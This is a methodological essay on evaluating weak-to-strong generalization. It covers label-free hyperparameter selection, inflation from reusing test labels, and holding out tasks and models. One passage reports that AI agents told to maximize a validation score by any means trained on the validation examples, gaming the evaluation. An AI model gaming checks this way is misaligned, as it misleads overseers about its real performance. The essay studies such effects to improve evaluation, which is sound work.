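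The researchers have to choose how much to weaken the model, and they pick the amount that gives the probe's predictions on easy questions the highest variance. For one model, Llama-3.1-8B, they compared this variance on 500 easy science questions with the Brier score on 100 hard ones. The Brier score is the average squared error of the predicted probabilities, so lower is better. Settings with higher variance tended to have better Brier scores, though the final choice used no hard questions. On two hard test sets, probes trained with dropout beat ordinary probes in 11 of 12 comparisons. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the Brier score for Llama's finished answers fell from 0.494 to 0.227.

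But more spread does not always mean better predictions. Llama got 24.7% of the GPQA questions right, and a probe that predicted 24.7% for every question would have had a Brier score of 0.186, better than the selected probe's. On an easy test set, where the models were right more than 90% of the time, the dropout probes did worse than ordinary ones in five of six comparisons. The variance rule suits this problem because the original predictions varied too little. Random predictions also vary a lot, so there is little reason to expect the same rule to find, say, the best training length for a strong student.

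### Agreement among several models

Another option is to train a student under every candidate setting, take the students' most common answer to each question as a provisional label, and choose the setting whose student matches these labels most often. This assumes that the students make different mistakes, so that the majority is usually right.

Kay and colleagues use a consensus of this kind as the starting point for their selection method, CODA. They tested it on 26 selection tasks with image and language models. Before CODA used any true labels, its choice was at least as good as those of the best existing label-free methods on 20 of the tasks.

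Consensus is harder to rely on when choosing among weak-to-strong students because they all learn from the same supervisor. If two of three candidates copy the supervisor's errors, the majority answer repeats those errors and the team picks one of the two. The consensus would be more informative if the students had different supervisors or were built on different pretrained models, as long as their errors differed.

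### Combining label-free criteria

If each criterion fails in some situations, a combination might be safer. Zhang, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Semi-Supervised Learning in the Era of Foundation Models*, combine seven criteria to tune semi-supervised image classifiers. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Train a model under each candidate setting.
2. Run every model on a validation set of unlabelled images.
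3. Compute the seven criteria for each model. Four of them measure how well two groupings of the images match, typically the clusters in the model's internal features and the classes it predicts. The others measure how compact and separate the clusters are, how varied the features are, and whether the predictions are both confident and spread over many classes.
4. Rank the settings on each criterion and choose the one with the lowest average rank.

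Zhang and colleagues applied this tuning procedure to six image datasets, with two amounts of labelled data for each. When every method was tuned this way, fine-tuning a pretrained model on the few labelled images alone often matched or beat the semi-supervised methods. They note that Oliver and colleagues had found something similar seven years earlier. Researchers in this field can now tune without held-out ground-truth labels, and the results are still much less favourable to semi-supervised learning than those in its original papers.

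A comparison under the average-rank rule does not show that the rule finds good settings. Lin, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) test this on the same six datasets in *AgentSSL*. They trained a large pool of models with methods designed by people, and had AI agents create a second pool by writing and improving complete training programs. For each pool, they calculated the *selection regret*, which is the test accuracy of the best candidate minus that of the candidate selected without the test labels.

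They applied the average-rank rule to the human-designed methods. For the agents, they selected by the score that had guided the search. In some runs this was an average of eight label-free criteria. In others it was "noisy validation", meaning accuracy on a small part of the labelled training examples. These labels are correct, unlike weak labels, but too few to give reliable scores. The table gives the regret in percentage points, first with the smaller and then the larger amount of labelled data.

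| Dataset | Human-designed methods, average rank | Agents, label-free criteria | Agents, noisy validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textures | 3.4 / 2.9 | 3.8 / 10.7 | 0.7 / 2.3 |
| Scenes | 4.7 / 1.7 | 1.9 / 3.6 | 0.1 / 0.1 |
| Aerial and satellite images | 14.6 / 1.9 | 14.4 / 2.3 | not run / 10.4 |
| Retinal disease | 23.9 / 42.7 | 24.1 / 18.6 | 38.1 / 47.3 |
| Counting objects | 15.6 / 20.3 | 13.6 / 3.2 | 0.0 / 2.7 |
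| Driving scenes | 9.1 / 17.5 | 10.5 / 21.0 | 8.2 / 19.8 |

The average-rank rule loses less than 5 points on textures and scenes, but up to 43 on retinal images, and about 13 on average. These figures are somewhat too high because the best of many test scores is partly lucky, but a loss of 40 points is too large to be due to luck. On the retinal images and driving scenes, both kinds of score that guided the agents could be negatively correlated with test accuracy. A team without the test labels could not have known which of the six situations it was in.

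A criterion computed only from a model's features gives the same score to every program that uses those features, even if the programs' accuracies are far apart. This applies to several programs written by the agents, which used the same frozen features from a pretrained model and differed only in how they turned these features into answers. A weak-to-strong team that trains only a probe on a frozen model would have the same problem.

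The regret also affects how to interpret the main result of Lin and colleagues. When the test labels are used to choose the best method on both sides, the agents' programs beat the human-designed methods in 8 of 12 settings, by up to 21.8 points. The two largest leads were on the retinal images, where the agents' programs scored 19 to 47 points lower when chosen without those labels.

### A small budget of expert labels

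If a team can get only a few expert answers, the most useful ones for telling the candidates apart are on questions where the candidates disagree. In the example with 1,000 questions, suppose that the students' right answers overlap as much as possible. They then disagree on only 150 questions, and the correcting student is right on 120 of those. If the experts label 25 questions drawn at random from all 1,000, the students will disagree on only about four of them. If the experts instead label 25 of the disagreements, the correcting student will be right on about 20 and the other student on about five.

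Kay and colleagues' CODA does this for many candidates at once. It uses the consensus labels to make a rough first estimate of how often each model confuses one class with another, then computes the probability that each model is the best. For every unlabelled example, it then estimates how much the true label would reduce the uncertainty about which model is best. An expert labels the most informative example, CODA updates its estimates, and the cycle repeats. CODA found a model within 1 point of the best with fewer than 25 labels in more than half of the trials, and with fewer than 100 labels in more than 80% of them.

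The tests by Lin and colleagues support selecting with a few true labels more than they support any particular algorithm. With at most 25 labels, this approach had much lower regret than selection by label-free criteria. But on the human-designed methods, labelling random examples did best on average. On one set of retinal images, CODA found the best program with fewer than 25 labels, but after 40 labels it switched to one that was 30 points worse.

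Labels used for selection are unavailable for training. Lin and colleagues compared training on all the labels and selecting settings without labels against training on half the labels and selecting with the other half. Splitting the labels gained 19 to 26 points on retinal images, depending on the selection algorithm, but lost 2 to 29 points on counting objects. Splitting helps when the label-free criteria fail, which a team can find out only by using labels.

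A small set of labelled questions can help to choose between students without showing that the chosen one is good enough. Farzaneh and Simeone (2026), in *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection From Tuning to Guarantees*, warn that a setting may have the lowest measured error by chance, especially when there is little data. They propose fixing an acceptable error rate first and keeping only settings that pass a statistical test for meeting it. With 25 randomly chosen questions, a single student would have to answer at least 22 correctly to show, at the usual 5% level, that its true accuracy is above 70%.

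They also describe how a few true labels can correct the bias in a large number of automatic ones. For the two students, experts would check a random sample of the validation questions and find that agreement with the weak labels overrates the copying student by about 18 points and underrates the correcting student by about 6. Correcting for these errors brings the estimates back to roughly 74% and 83%, which puts the correcting student ahead. The correction is reliable only if the sample is random and large enough, and if the experts are right about questions that the supervisor gets wrong.

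### Reporting both scores

Since none of these substitutes is reliable in all cases, a paper should report each method's PGR twice, once with settings chosen without the ground-truth labels and once with settings chosen using them. Both choices should be made from the same candidate settings, and both scores should come from test examples that weren't used to choose the settings. The difference between the two scores shows how much the method's success depends on having ground-truth labels to choose its settings.

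A team has to fix its label-free rule before anyone sees the task's ground-truth scores. If it tries all the substitutes described above and reports the one with the highest PGR, it has used the ground-truth labels to choose the rule. The team should make such comparisons on development tasks.

The average PGR over all candidate settings serves as a baseline for the two scores, as the average wording did for Perez and colleagues. In the worked example, weak-label tuning gives a PGR of 0.20, ground-truth tuning gives 0.65, and picking a setting at random gives 0.425 on average, so tuning on the weak labels is worse than picking at random. The difference of 0.45 between ground-truth and weak-label tuning shows that the method's students can recover most of the gap, but that a team without ground-truth labels would not know which student to keep.

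## How repeated checks against the same labels inflate a result

When a team scores many versions of a method on its development tasks, the best score usually overstates how well that version performs, just as a student model's best score over a training run does. The size of the overstatement depends on how noisy each score is, how many versions the team tried, how similar they were, and whether early scores shaped later versions.

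### Noise in a single score

If a student's true accuracy is 70%, its measured accuracy on 1,000 questions has a standard error of about 1.45 percentage points. If the weak and ceiling scores stay fixed, that is a standard error of 0.07 in PGR when those scores are 20 points apart, and 0.29 when they are 5 points apart.

The weak and ceiling scores are noisy too. With a supervisor at 60%, a ceiling at 80% and a separate set of 1,000 questions for each model, the standard error as a fraction of the 20-point gap rises from 0.07 to about 0.09. Giving all three models the same questions helps, because an unusually hard set lowers all three scores.

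Two variants of a method are also easier to compare on the same questions. If two students each score 70% on separate sets of 1,000 questions, the difference between their scores has a standard error of about 2 points. On a shared set of 1,000, only the questions that one student gets right and the other gets wrong affect the difference. If there are 100 such questions, the standard error is 1 point.

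None of this includes the randomness of training. The same method gives a slightly different student each time, depending on the *seed*, the number that sets the random choices made during training. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert, 2026) cites an earlier experiment with up to 10,000 seeds on two image datasets. Accuracy varied little on average, but it was easy to find seeds with significantly better or worse results. A team that reports its best run may therefore have found a good seed rather than a good method. Testing on new questions may not reveal this, because that student may really be better than others trained the same way. To find out, the team would have to repeat the training with other seeds.

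### Picking the best of many variants

If the team tries 100 variants that all have a true accuracy of 70%, with independent errors, the best of them will on average score about 2.5 standard errors, or 3.6 points, too high. With a 20-point gap between supervisor and ceiling, a true PGR of 0.5 would then be measured as 0.68. With a 5-point gap, it would be measured as 1.23, so a student halfway between supervisor and ceiling would appear to beat the ceiling.

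| Variants tried | Excess, in standard errors | Excess accuracy, in points | Excess PGR, 20-point gap | Excess PGR, 5-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 2.2 | 0.11 | 0.45 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 3.6 | 0.18 | 0.73 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 4.7 | 0.23 | 0.94 |

When a team tests many variants against the same labels and reports the best score, the first ten variants inflate that score almost as much as the next 990. A team that tries only a handful of settings therefore already has a good part of the bias. Adding test questions reduces the inflation slowly, since halving it takes four times as many questions.

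Selection achieves nothing in this example because all the variants are equally good. Usually some are better than others, and then part of the winner's lead is real. If the variants' true accuracies have a standard deviation of 1.45 points, the same as the noise, the best-scoring of 100 variants appears about 5 points better than the average variant, and half of that lead is real. If the standard deviation of the true accuracies is three times as large, only about a tenth of the lead is luck. Selection is therefore least trustworthy when the variants barely differ, as is often the case late in a project, when the team has settled on a method and is adjusting its settings.

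Real variants are also far from independent. They typically fine-tune the same pretrained model on the same weak labels, so they get mostly the same questions right. If the test set happens to have many questions that suit all of them, all their scores rise together. Picking the highest-scoring variant adds further inflation only through luck on the questions where the variants differ.

If two students each have 70% accuracy and their errors are independent, one is right and the other wrong on 42% of the questions (2 × 0.7 × 0.3). If each pair of variants differs in this way on only 10%, the expected excess is multiplied by √(0.10/0.42), or about 0.49. The best of 100 variants then scores 1.8 points too high instead of 3.6, and a true PGR of 0.5 is measured as 0.59.

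In weak-to-strong experiments, the weak labels make the variants more alike. Burns and colleagues found that students trained by ordinary fine-tuning consistently had high agreement with their supervisor, in many cases noticeably higher than the supervisor's own accuracy. On yes-no questions, two students that each agree with the supervisor 90% of the time can differ from each other on at most 20% of questions. The confidence-based objective improved the students and significantly lowered their agreement with the supervisor. Variants of such a method therefore have more room to differ from each other, so chance can raise the best variant's score further.

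### When each score shapes the next variant

So far the team has listed its variants before seeing any scores, but few researchers work that way. Most would see that the twelfth variant did well, modify it, score the new version, and repeat the process. These choices are *adaptive*, meaning that they depend on earlier scores against the same labels.

For a list fixed in advance, there is a simple guarantee. With a probability of at least 95%, all k scores lie within

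√( ln(2k / 0.05) / 2n )

of the variants' true accuracies, where n is the number of test questions and ln is the natural logarithm. The formula divides the 5% risk of a larger error equally among the variants. Large errors are so rare that dividing the risk by 100 widens the margin only a little. With 1,000 questions, the margin is 4.3 points for one variant, 6.4 points for 100 and 7.3 points for 1,000. It grows with the square root of (log k)/n.

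Adaptive choice breaks this guarantee because the list now depends on chance variation in the scores. Suppose the team learns only whether each variant passed some mark, and uses that to decide what to build next. One check can lead to two different paths, and k checks can lead to 2ᵏ. The guarantee has to cover every method the team might have ended up with, including those it never built, because a slightly different test set would have led to them. Replacing k with 2ᵏ turns the logarithm of k into a multiple of k, so the margin grows with the square root of k/n. For 100 checks on 1,000 questions, the margin is 19 points instead of 6.4.

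That calculation gives only an upper limit, but Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) point out in *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* that the bad case can occur, even with a single adaptive step. When an analyst scores everything on the same examples and sees the exact results, the number of examples needed can grow in proportion to the number of adaptive checks, rather than with the logarithm of their number, as it does for checks fixed in advance. Algorithms that limit what each score reveals can reduce the number of examples needed.

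Random guessing shows how repeated checks inflate a result. Suppose 100 guessers answer a test of 1,000 yes-no questions by tossing coins. A team scores each guesser against the labels and reverses all the answers of anyone who got less than half right. Every guesser now scores at least 50% on this test, and the average is about 51.3%. The team then takes the guessers' majority answer to each question. These majority answers are about 60% correct, although no guesser knows anything. With 1,000 guessers, they are about 79% correct.

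| Guessers scored | Best single guesser | Majority vote | True accuracy of either |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 52% | 53% | 50% |
| 100 | 54% | 60% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 55% | 79% | 50% |

Each score contains a little information about the answer key, and the vote combines it. The vote's expected accuracy is roughly Φ(√(2k/πn)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, so the ratio k/n determines how much the result is inflated, as in the adaptive bound. The original guessers' scores are all about as accurate as the guarantee for fixed lists implies. Only the score of the last entry, which the team built from the others' scores, is badly wrong.

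The same thing can happen in a procedure that looks careful. In a second paper from the same year, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, generated 20,000 examples, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random label, and divided them equally into a training set and a holdout set. Nothing in the attributes could predict the label. Their simulated analyst then built a classifier in three steps:

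1. She measured how strongly each attribute correlated with the label in the training set.
2. She checked each correlation against the holdout set and kept the attribute only if both correlations had the same sign and were at least one standard deviation from zero.
3. She took the 500 attributes with the strongest training correlations among those that remained, and let them vote.

The classifier scored over 63% on both the training set and the holdout set, but 50% on fresh data. The holdout set had been used only to discard attributes that failed to replicate. But about 5% of useless attributes, roughly 500 out of 10,000, pass this check by chance because they happen to fit the holdout set. Dwork and colleagues note that cross-validation, in which training and validation data swap roles, would not have helped, because the same data would still have been used both to select the attributes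 and to test the result.

These examples are extreme in that the small lucky gains from guesses and random attributes add up without interfering with each other. The parts of a training recipe interact, so if a learning rate, a filter threshold and an extra term in the objective each gained a point by luck, combining them rarely gives a student all three points. A method that averages many students, or keeps a long list of filters because each one raised the score, is more like combining guesses.

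### Fitting the sample and fitting the task

All the errors above occur because the method, or its reported score, fits the particular questions in the test set. Testing on fresh questions from the same task exposes this fault. The score of the best of 100 equally good variants drops from 0.68 back to 0.5, and the voting guessers drop back to 50%.

A method can also overfit to the task or the models. The confidence objective of Burns and colleagues assumes that half of the correct answers are yes. On a balanced dataset, this assumption helps as much with fresh questions as with the old ones, because the fresh ones are balanced too. Similarly, a filter threshold may suit the errors of one supervisor, and a learning rate may suit one pretrained model. The team could score the same pair of models on a million newly labeled questions from the same task and see no drop, because the problem can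 appear only with a new task or a new model.

Selection can cause this second fault even when the questions add no noise. Suppose each task has unlimited test questions, so the team knows every variant's PGR on it exactly. Each of 100 variants has an average PGR of 0.5 over all the tasks the team might care about, but its PGR varies from task to task with a standard deviation of 0.2. The team compares the variants on eight development tasks, the number of datasets on which Burns and colleagues tuned their settings. A variant's average over eight tasks has a standard error of 0.2/√8, or about 0.07, and the best of 100 independent variants again scores about 0.68.

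A retest on new questions from the same eight tasks would give the same figure, while a retest on new tasks would bring it down to 0.5. The sample size for this fault is the number of tasks, so adding thousands of questions per task does not help. The problem is usually worse for models, because a team that develops its method on a single pair of models has a sample size of one.

A team can tell the two faults apart by scoring the final method again on fresh questions from the development tasks and on new tasks. If the PGR is 0.68 on the development questions, 0.60 on the fresh questions and 0.45 on the new tasks, the first drop, of 0.08, measures overfitting to the development questions. The second, of 0.15, measures overfitting to the development tasks, provided that the new tasks are not harder for all methods.

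### What researchers have measured

In theory, repeated checks against the same labels can greatly inflate a result. Researchers have looked for this inflation in ordinary machine learning, where people have scored models against the same few test sets for years, and have mostly found little.

Kaggle, a company that hosts data-analysis competitions, provides a natural experiment. Competitors can submit repeatedly and see their scores on a public ranking, but a separate test set, used only once, decides the final ranking. In 2015, in the paper on statistical validity, Dwork and colleagues cited these competitions as "clear evidence" that reuse leads to overfitting. Four years later Roelofs, Shankar and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, systematically compared public and final rankings in over one hundred of them. They found little evidence of substantial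 overfitting, and called this somewhat surprising. (Moritz Hardt is an author of both papers.)

At about the same time, Recht and colleagues collected new test images for two of the most heavily reused image datasets, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, following the original procedures as closely as they could. Fregonara and colleagues report that accuracy fell by 3–15% on the new CIFAR-10 images and by 11–14% on the new ImageNet images. Most of the drop seems to come from slight differences between the old and new images rather than from overfitting. Models that had done better on the old images also did better on the new ones, in a nearly straight-line relationship. If years of reuse had produced the progress on the old test sets, much of that progress should have disappeared on the new images.

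Fregonara and colleagues measured the effect directly by doing what textbooks forbid. For each of eight model architectures on five datasets, they made 30 runs. In each run they divided the data at random and trained 30 models with random settings. They then picked the best model twice, once by its validation score and once by its test score, and compared the test accuracy of the two choices. Three of the datasets gave these results:

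| Dataset | Gain from choosing on the test set, in points (range over architectures) | Runs with no gain |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 0.08–0.18 | 48.3% |
| MNIST-1D (simplified digits) | 0.72–1.56 | 41.2% |
| MRPC (recognizing paraphrases) | 0.99–1.58 | 12.9% |

When there was no gain, it was nearly always because choosing by either score gave the same model. Choosing on the test set also hardly changed the ranking of the architectures. It swapped one neighbouring pair on each of two datasets and did not change the other three rankings. When the researchers scored the chosen CIFAR-10 models on 2,000 new images, the advantage from using the test set was too small to distinguish from noise. They conclude that authors can tune on the test set as long as they disclose it.

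The experiment does not support that conclusion in general, for reasons the paper lists. The settings were chosen at random, so the scores of the first 29 models had no influence on the thirtieth. A person who adjusts settings by hand, or a search program that learns from earlier results, could overfit more. Thirty trials is also a small number, although a repeat with 100 trials for one architecture gave similar results.

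### Why reuse has done so little harm

The similarity of the variants explains part of it. Mania and colleagues argued in 2019 that models in realistic research often make highly similar predictions, and they proved tighter error bounds for that case (described in Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026, *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*).

Another explanation is that researchers ignore most scores. They react only when a model clearly beats the previous best, so the test set influences them only a few times. In the counting argument above, this removes most of the paths. If a team makes 50 checks, learns only whether each one set a new record, and sees at most seven records, there are about 14 million possible patterns of results up to the seventh record, compared with about 10¹⁵ for 50 unrestricted yes-or-no answers.

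Bertran and colleagues cite work by Feldman and colleagues showing that tests with more possible answers are harder to exploit. A guesser who learns that a yes-no answer is wrong knows the right one, but on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, 999 possible answers remain.

Bertran and colleagues propose that successful recipes for building models are short. They had AI agents develop models on eight datasets. The agents made up to several hundred attempts and received a validation score after each one. Scores on the validation set and on a hidden holdout set stayed close throughout. The researchers then compressed each improved recipe into a prompt of at most 32 tokens (words or parts of words), which is too short to contain much information about individual validation examples. They gave the prompt to a fresh agent that had the training data but no access to the validation set. For 38 of the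 41 improvements, the fresh agent matched the original result to within 5%.

This is better as evidence than as a guarantee. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and 5,000 validation examples, the paper's formula allows an error of about 20 points for a 32-token prompt, and the paper describes the bound as loose. The short prompts also rely on what the fresh agent already knows about machine learning.

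### Where the reassurance fails

The same agents did overfit once Bertran and colleagues gave them the validation examples and told them to maximize the validation score by any means. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the holdout result, often because the agents had trained on the validation examples. Overfitting also occurs in ordinary tuning. A 2025 reanalysis by Schneider and colleagues, which Bertran and colleagues cite, found that overfitting through the choice of settings was common and usually mild, but occasionally bad enough to select settings worse than the default.

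*How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) raises a more serious challenge. Reacting only to new records protects researchers only if there are few records. A single overall score gives a model one record to beat, but with scores for ten tasks, it can be the best at reading, at maths or under any weighting of the ten, and each of these records can guide what the developer does next. Allouah and Duchi prove that, in the worst case, the test-set size needed for reliable scores grows exponentially with the number of criteria until it is proportional to the square root of the number of submissions. To reach that point, the number of criteria need only be proportional to the logarithm of the number of submissions.

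They then attacked four public benchmarks for language models with a version of the guessers' trick. They used two existing models to make thousands of "routers", random rules that send each question to one model or the other. They saw restricted feedback on these routers, combined the promising ones by majority vote and submitted the result. In one condition, they saw a router's overall score only when it set a new record. In the other, they saw a router's score on each task unless an earlier entry had matched or beaten it on every task. A router was a "false winner" if it ranked first against the genuine models on the reused questions but not on held-out ones.

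The attack produced a false winner in an average of 49% of trials with overall scores and 95% with task-by-task scores. On HELM Lite, a benchmark with ten scenarios, the rates were under 1% with overall scores and 99% with task-by-task scores. No router ranked first on the held-out questions in any trial. The attacks were deliberate and used 2,048 or 32,768 submissions. Allouah and Duchi leave open how often the same weakness affects ordinary development, but they add, citing *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), that the commercial stakes of language-model rankings give developers an incentive to game them.

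### How alignment experiments differ

The reassuring studies mostly show that models keep their ranking when all of them are chosen on the test set, because this raises their scores by a similar amount. PGR lacks this protection if a team picks the best of 100 student variants but trains only one supervisor and one ceiling, because luck then raises only the student's score. A 3.6-point rise in that score alone would lift a PGR of 0.5 to 0.68, while the same rise in all three scores would leave it at 0.5. Comparing a heavily tuned new method with ordinary fine-tuning that the team ran only once has the same flaw. Fregonara and colleagues warn that comparing models tuned on different data favours those tuned on the test set.

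Performance gap recovered (PGR) divides the gain over the weak supervisor by the gap between the weak supervisor and the strong ceiling, so the same lucky gain raises PGR more when the gap is small. On MRPC, choosing on the test set gained an average of 1.3 points, about as much as accuracy varied from run to run. In a weak-to-strong experiment, a gain of 1.3 points would add 0.06 to PGR if the gap were 20 points and 0.26 if it were 5 points.

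Test sets in this field also tend to be small. Bertran and colleagues' classification tasks had 5,000 to 50,000 validation examples, and GSM8K, which Shi and colleagues used, has 1,319 maths problems in its test set. The tasks usually have few possible answers, too. Burns and colleagues gave the models only two options in two of their three settings, so those settings lacked the protection that ImageNet gets from its 1,000 classes.

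Burns and colleagues also had a separate score for every combination of task, supervisor and student. With that many scores, a team can always find some measure on which its latest variant is the best so far, which is the situation that worries Allouah and Duchi. Burns and colleagues checked against ground truth many times but don't report how many, and without that number nobody can estimate even roughly how much the checks inflated their results.

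The inflation is smaller when a human team tests variants of a weak-to-strong method. The variants are similar because they share a pretrained model and a set of weak labels, and the team can complete only so many training runs. With a few dozen related variants, a few thousand test questions and a 20-point gap, fitting the sample probably adds a few hundredths to the PGR. That is too little to explain an improvement like the one Burns and colleagues reported for the confidence objective, from about 25% to nearly 80% of the gap. The estimate does not apply to AI agents that can check thousands of variants.

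Fitting the task is harder to dismiss, because the older evidence barely covers it. A Kaggle competition's final test set contains new examples of the same problem, so it can only expose a fit to the sample. The rebuilt ImageNet test comes a little closer, since accuracy fell by 11–14% even though the new test was a faithful attempt to reproduce the same task. In principle, such a shift could leave PGR unchanged, if the new accuracies of the supervisor, the student and the ceiling were all the same linear function of their old ones, as was roughly true of the ImageNet models. But those models had all learned from the dataset's own labels. A student that learned from a supervisor's mistakes may not follow the same linear relationship when a new task brings different mistakes.

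## Keeping whole tasks and models out of development

A team that wants to know whether its method works only on the development tasks needs to test it on tasks and models that were not used to develop it. Writing more questions for the development tasks can't settle this. Burns and colleagues held out some tasks and some models, and they disclose enough for a reader to work out most of what this achieved.

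### What the OpenAI team kept back

Burns and colleagues tuned their settings on eight of the 22 language datasets, using only the smaller models. They did not use GPT-4 or the other 14 datasets for tuning. In an appendix, they write that they held out "most of the datasets", which fits 14 of 22 (64%), but in a footnote to the main text they write "about half". These descriptions could both be true if, during development, the team saw scores for three of the 14 datasets without tuning on them and never scored the other 11. Only those 11 would then be held-out tasks in the strict sense. In the 2024 conference version, they repeat "about half" and no longer mention that they had checked against ground truth "many times".

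The figure of eight datasets applies to settings such as the weight α in the confidence objective, but the objective itself was chosen through a wider search. Burns and colleagues list ten other approaches they tried, including training only on the weak labels the supervisor was most confident about and averaging the student's weights during training. Most brought little or no improvement. The first positive results for the confidence objective, and for chains of supervisors, came from linear probes, which are much faster to train than whole models. The footnote is about holding tasks out "while iterating on methods", so it presumably covers these early experiments too.

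Outsiders can check only part of this. For confidentiality, the team replaced the datasets' names in its plots with numbers from a random sequence, and the tuned datasets are numbers 5 to 12. If the team had picked eight datasets first and then shuffled the whole list, the chance of those eight getting consecutive numbers would be about 1 in 21,000. More likely, the team either shuffled first and picked eight in a row, which amounts to a random choice, or numbered the datasets so that the tuned ones stayed together, but the paper doesn't say which.

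### The rise from 25% to nearly 80%

The confidence objective's rise in median PGR, from about 25% to nearly 80%, came with GPT-4 as the student, so it is a result on a held-out model. It is only partly a result on held-out tasks, because the median covers all 22 datasets:

| | Eight tuned datasets | Other 14 datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller students | Development scores | New tasks |
| GPT-4 as the student | New model | New tasks and a new model |

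The headline figure, a median of 80% over 22 tasks, combines both cells of the bottom row. At least 11 tasks must therefore have scored 80% or higher. If all eight tuned datasets did, only three of the other 14 would need to, and the remaining 11 could have scored far lower.

Nothing suggests that this happened. Burns and colleagues report dramatic improvements on most of the datasets and nearly complete recovery of the gap on many, and they plot every dataset separately. The tuned datasets are numbers 5 to 12, so readers can estimate the median for the other 14 from the plots. The team could have printed that median next to the pooled one, so that readers would not have to estimate it.

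Other evidence suggests that the method works as its designers intended. Students trained with the confidence objective copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes. In a handful of settings, their answers even matched the true answers more often than they matched the supervisor's labels they had trained on, which is unlikely to result from a lucky choice of weight.

The weight itself is harder to explain. The team set α, the weight on the student's own rounded answer, to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for all the others. If the supervisor is certain of "yes" and the student leans towards "no", the two answers have equal weight and cancel out once α reaches 0.5. At 0.75, the student's answer prevails. GPT-4 could therefore overrule a completely certain supervisor, but the smaller students could not.

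Burns and colleagues report the two values but don't say why they chose them. They may have noticed that larger students did better with a larger weight and extended the trend to GPT-4, or reasoned that a more capable student deserves more trust. Either would be legitimate, unlike choosing 0.75 after seeing GPT-4's scores, which would also contradict their statement that they tuned only on smaller models. A reader can't tell how much the choice mattered without GPT-4's result at 0.5. The rule is also incomplete for reuse, because it doesn't define which students count as "largest" in a new set of models.

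### Chess puzzles and raters' preferences

The other two settings had one task each, so the team could not develop a method on one task and test it on another. On chess, the ground-truth scores showed that ordinary fine-tuning recovered much of the gap when supervisor and student were close in size, but little when they were far apart. The team concluded that several small steps might work better than one large one and tried a chain of supervisors, which improved PGR, especially for the larger students. This experiment still included a model not used in development, GPT-4, but it tested the idea on the same task that had prompted it.

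In preliminary experiments that effectively tested the chain on new tasks, Burns and colleagues found that it helped only slightly on the language tasks and not at all on predicting raters' preferences. These results fit the team's explanation, since PGR on those tasks did not fall as the gap between supervisor and student grew.

For raters' preferences, the best valid method was a third one, the extra training on the text of the conversations. The paper's opening comparison shows the best method in each setting, so its three successes come from three different methods. Its result on raters' preferences also comes from a student at about the level of GPT-3.5 rather than GPT-4. The preference data combined several datasets used to train ChatGPT's reward models, and the team could in principle have used one of these datasets as a held-out task.

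### Faults that a new task exposes, and faults that a new model exposes

A held-out task exposes tricks that depend on a particular dataset. Burns and colleagues built an artificial case by flipping the correct labels of the longest examples until the error rate matched a real supervisor's. Student models learned these errors much faster than a real supervisor's. A filter that discards long questions would look excellent on that dataset, but scoring it on a second dataset where the supervisor's errors have nothing to do with length would show that it is useless there.

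A held-out task can test whether a method relies on a property of the development tasks only if it lacks that property. All 22 language datasets had the even balance of answers that the confidence objective assumes, so the 14 datasets kept out of the tuning could not show how the objective performs when answers are unbalanced.

Testing on a held-out model reveals settings that work only at one scale or with one kind of model. The confidence objective did slightly worse than ordinary fine-tuning with the smaller students, but much better when the gap between supervisor and student was large. A team with access only to small models would have dropped it. Results from ordinary fine-tuning are no easier to extrapolate, because its PGR rose with student size on the language tasks but fell on chess. Holding out GPT-4 was therefore a test the method could have failed.

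It was a test of scale only, because the smaller models shared GPT-4's general architecture and pretraining data. A method can also depend on the family of models it was developed on. In *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items* (2026), a study of how to rank language models with fewer test questions, researchers chose a fixed set of questions using 14 models from the OpenAI, Llama and Gemini families, then used it to rank three models from other families. The ranking was perfect on five of nine combinations of dataset and metric. On both metrics for TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, it was roughly the reverse of the true one, and nothing in the results indicated the problem. Three models can fall into the right order by chance one time in six, so no single success or failure should count for much. But a researcher who had looked only at the original 14 models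 would have had no reason to expect the failures.

A team can also keep a weak supervisor model out of development. When Burns and colleagues trained student models on several sets of artificial weak labels with the same accuracy but different kinds of errors, the results varied widely. A method tuned on one small model's mistakes may therefore fail with another small model that is wrong just as often.

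### How many tasks to hold out

The simplest way to judge a method on held-out tasks is to count the tasks on which it beats ordinary fine-tuning. If the two were equally good, each task would be like a coin toss. Winning on 11 of 14 tasks then has a two-sided p-value of 0.057, meaning that coin tosses would give a split at least that uneven about 6% of the time. Winning on 12 of 14 gives a p-value of 0.013. With four held-out tasks, even winning on all of them gives a p-value of 0.125.

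This calculation, called a sign test, needs more tasks than most teams hold out. The last column below assumes that the method helps on 80% of tasks of this kind.

| Held-out tasks | Wins needed for p below 0.05 | Chance of getting them |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Not possible | 0% |
| 8 | 8 | 17% |
| 14 | 12 | 45% |
| 20 | 15 | 80% |

A team with 14 held-out tasks would miss the usual standard of statistical significance more than half the time, even if its method helps on four tasks out of five.

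The sign test ignores how large each win is. If a method's effect on PGR varies between tasks with a standard deviation of 0.3, the average over 14 tasks has a standard error of 0.08. An average gain of 0.5 would be more than six standard errors from zero, and even four tasks would be enough to detect it. An average gain of 0.1 would be too small to distinguish from noise. Burns and colleagues found a large improvement, but most refinements of an existing method produce small ones, which a handful of held-out tasks can't confirm, although they can rule out a large loss.

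### Related tasks

These calculations assume that the tasks are independent. Four of the 22 language datasets come from one collection, ETHICS, with separate parts on justice, duty, virtue and utility. Two others are about sentiment. If a method suits the way the ETHICS scenarios are written, it will probably win on all four parts, and those four wins are then closer to one independent win.

This can change the conclusion. Suppose the 14 tasks included all four ETHICS datasets, and the method won on 11 tasks, including those four. Counting ETHICS as one task leaves eight wins on 11 tasks and raises the p-value from 0.057 to 0.23.

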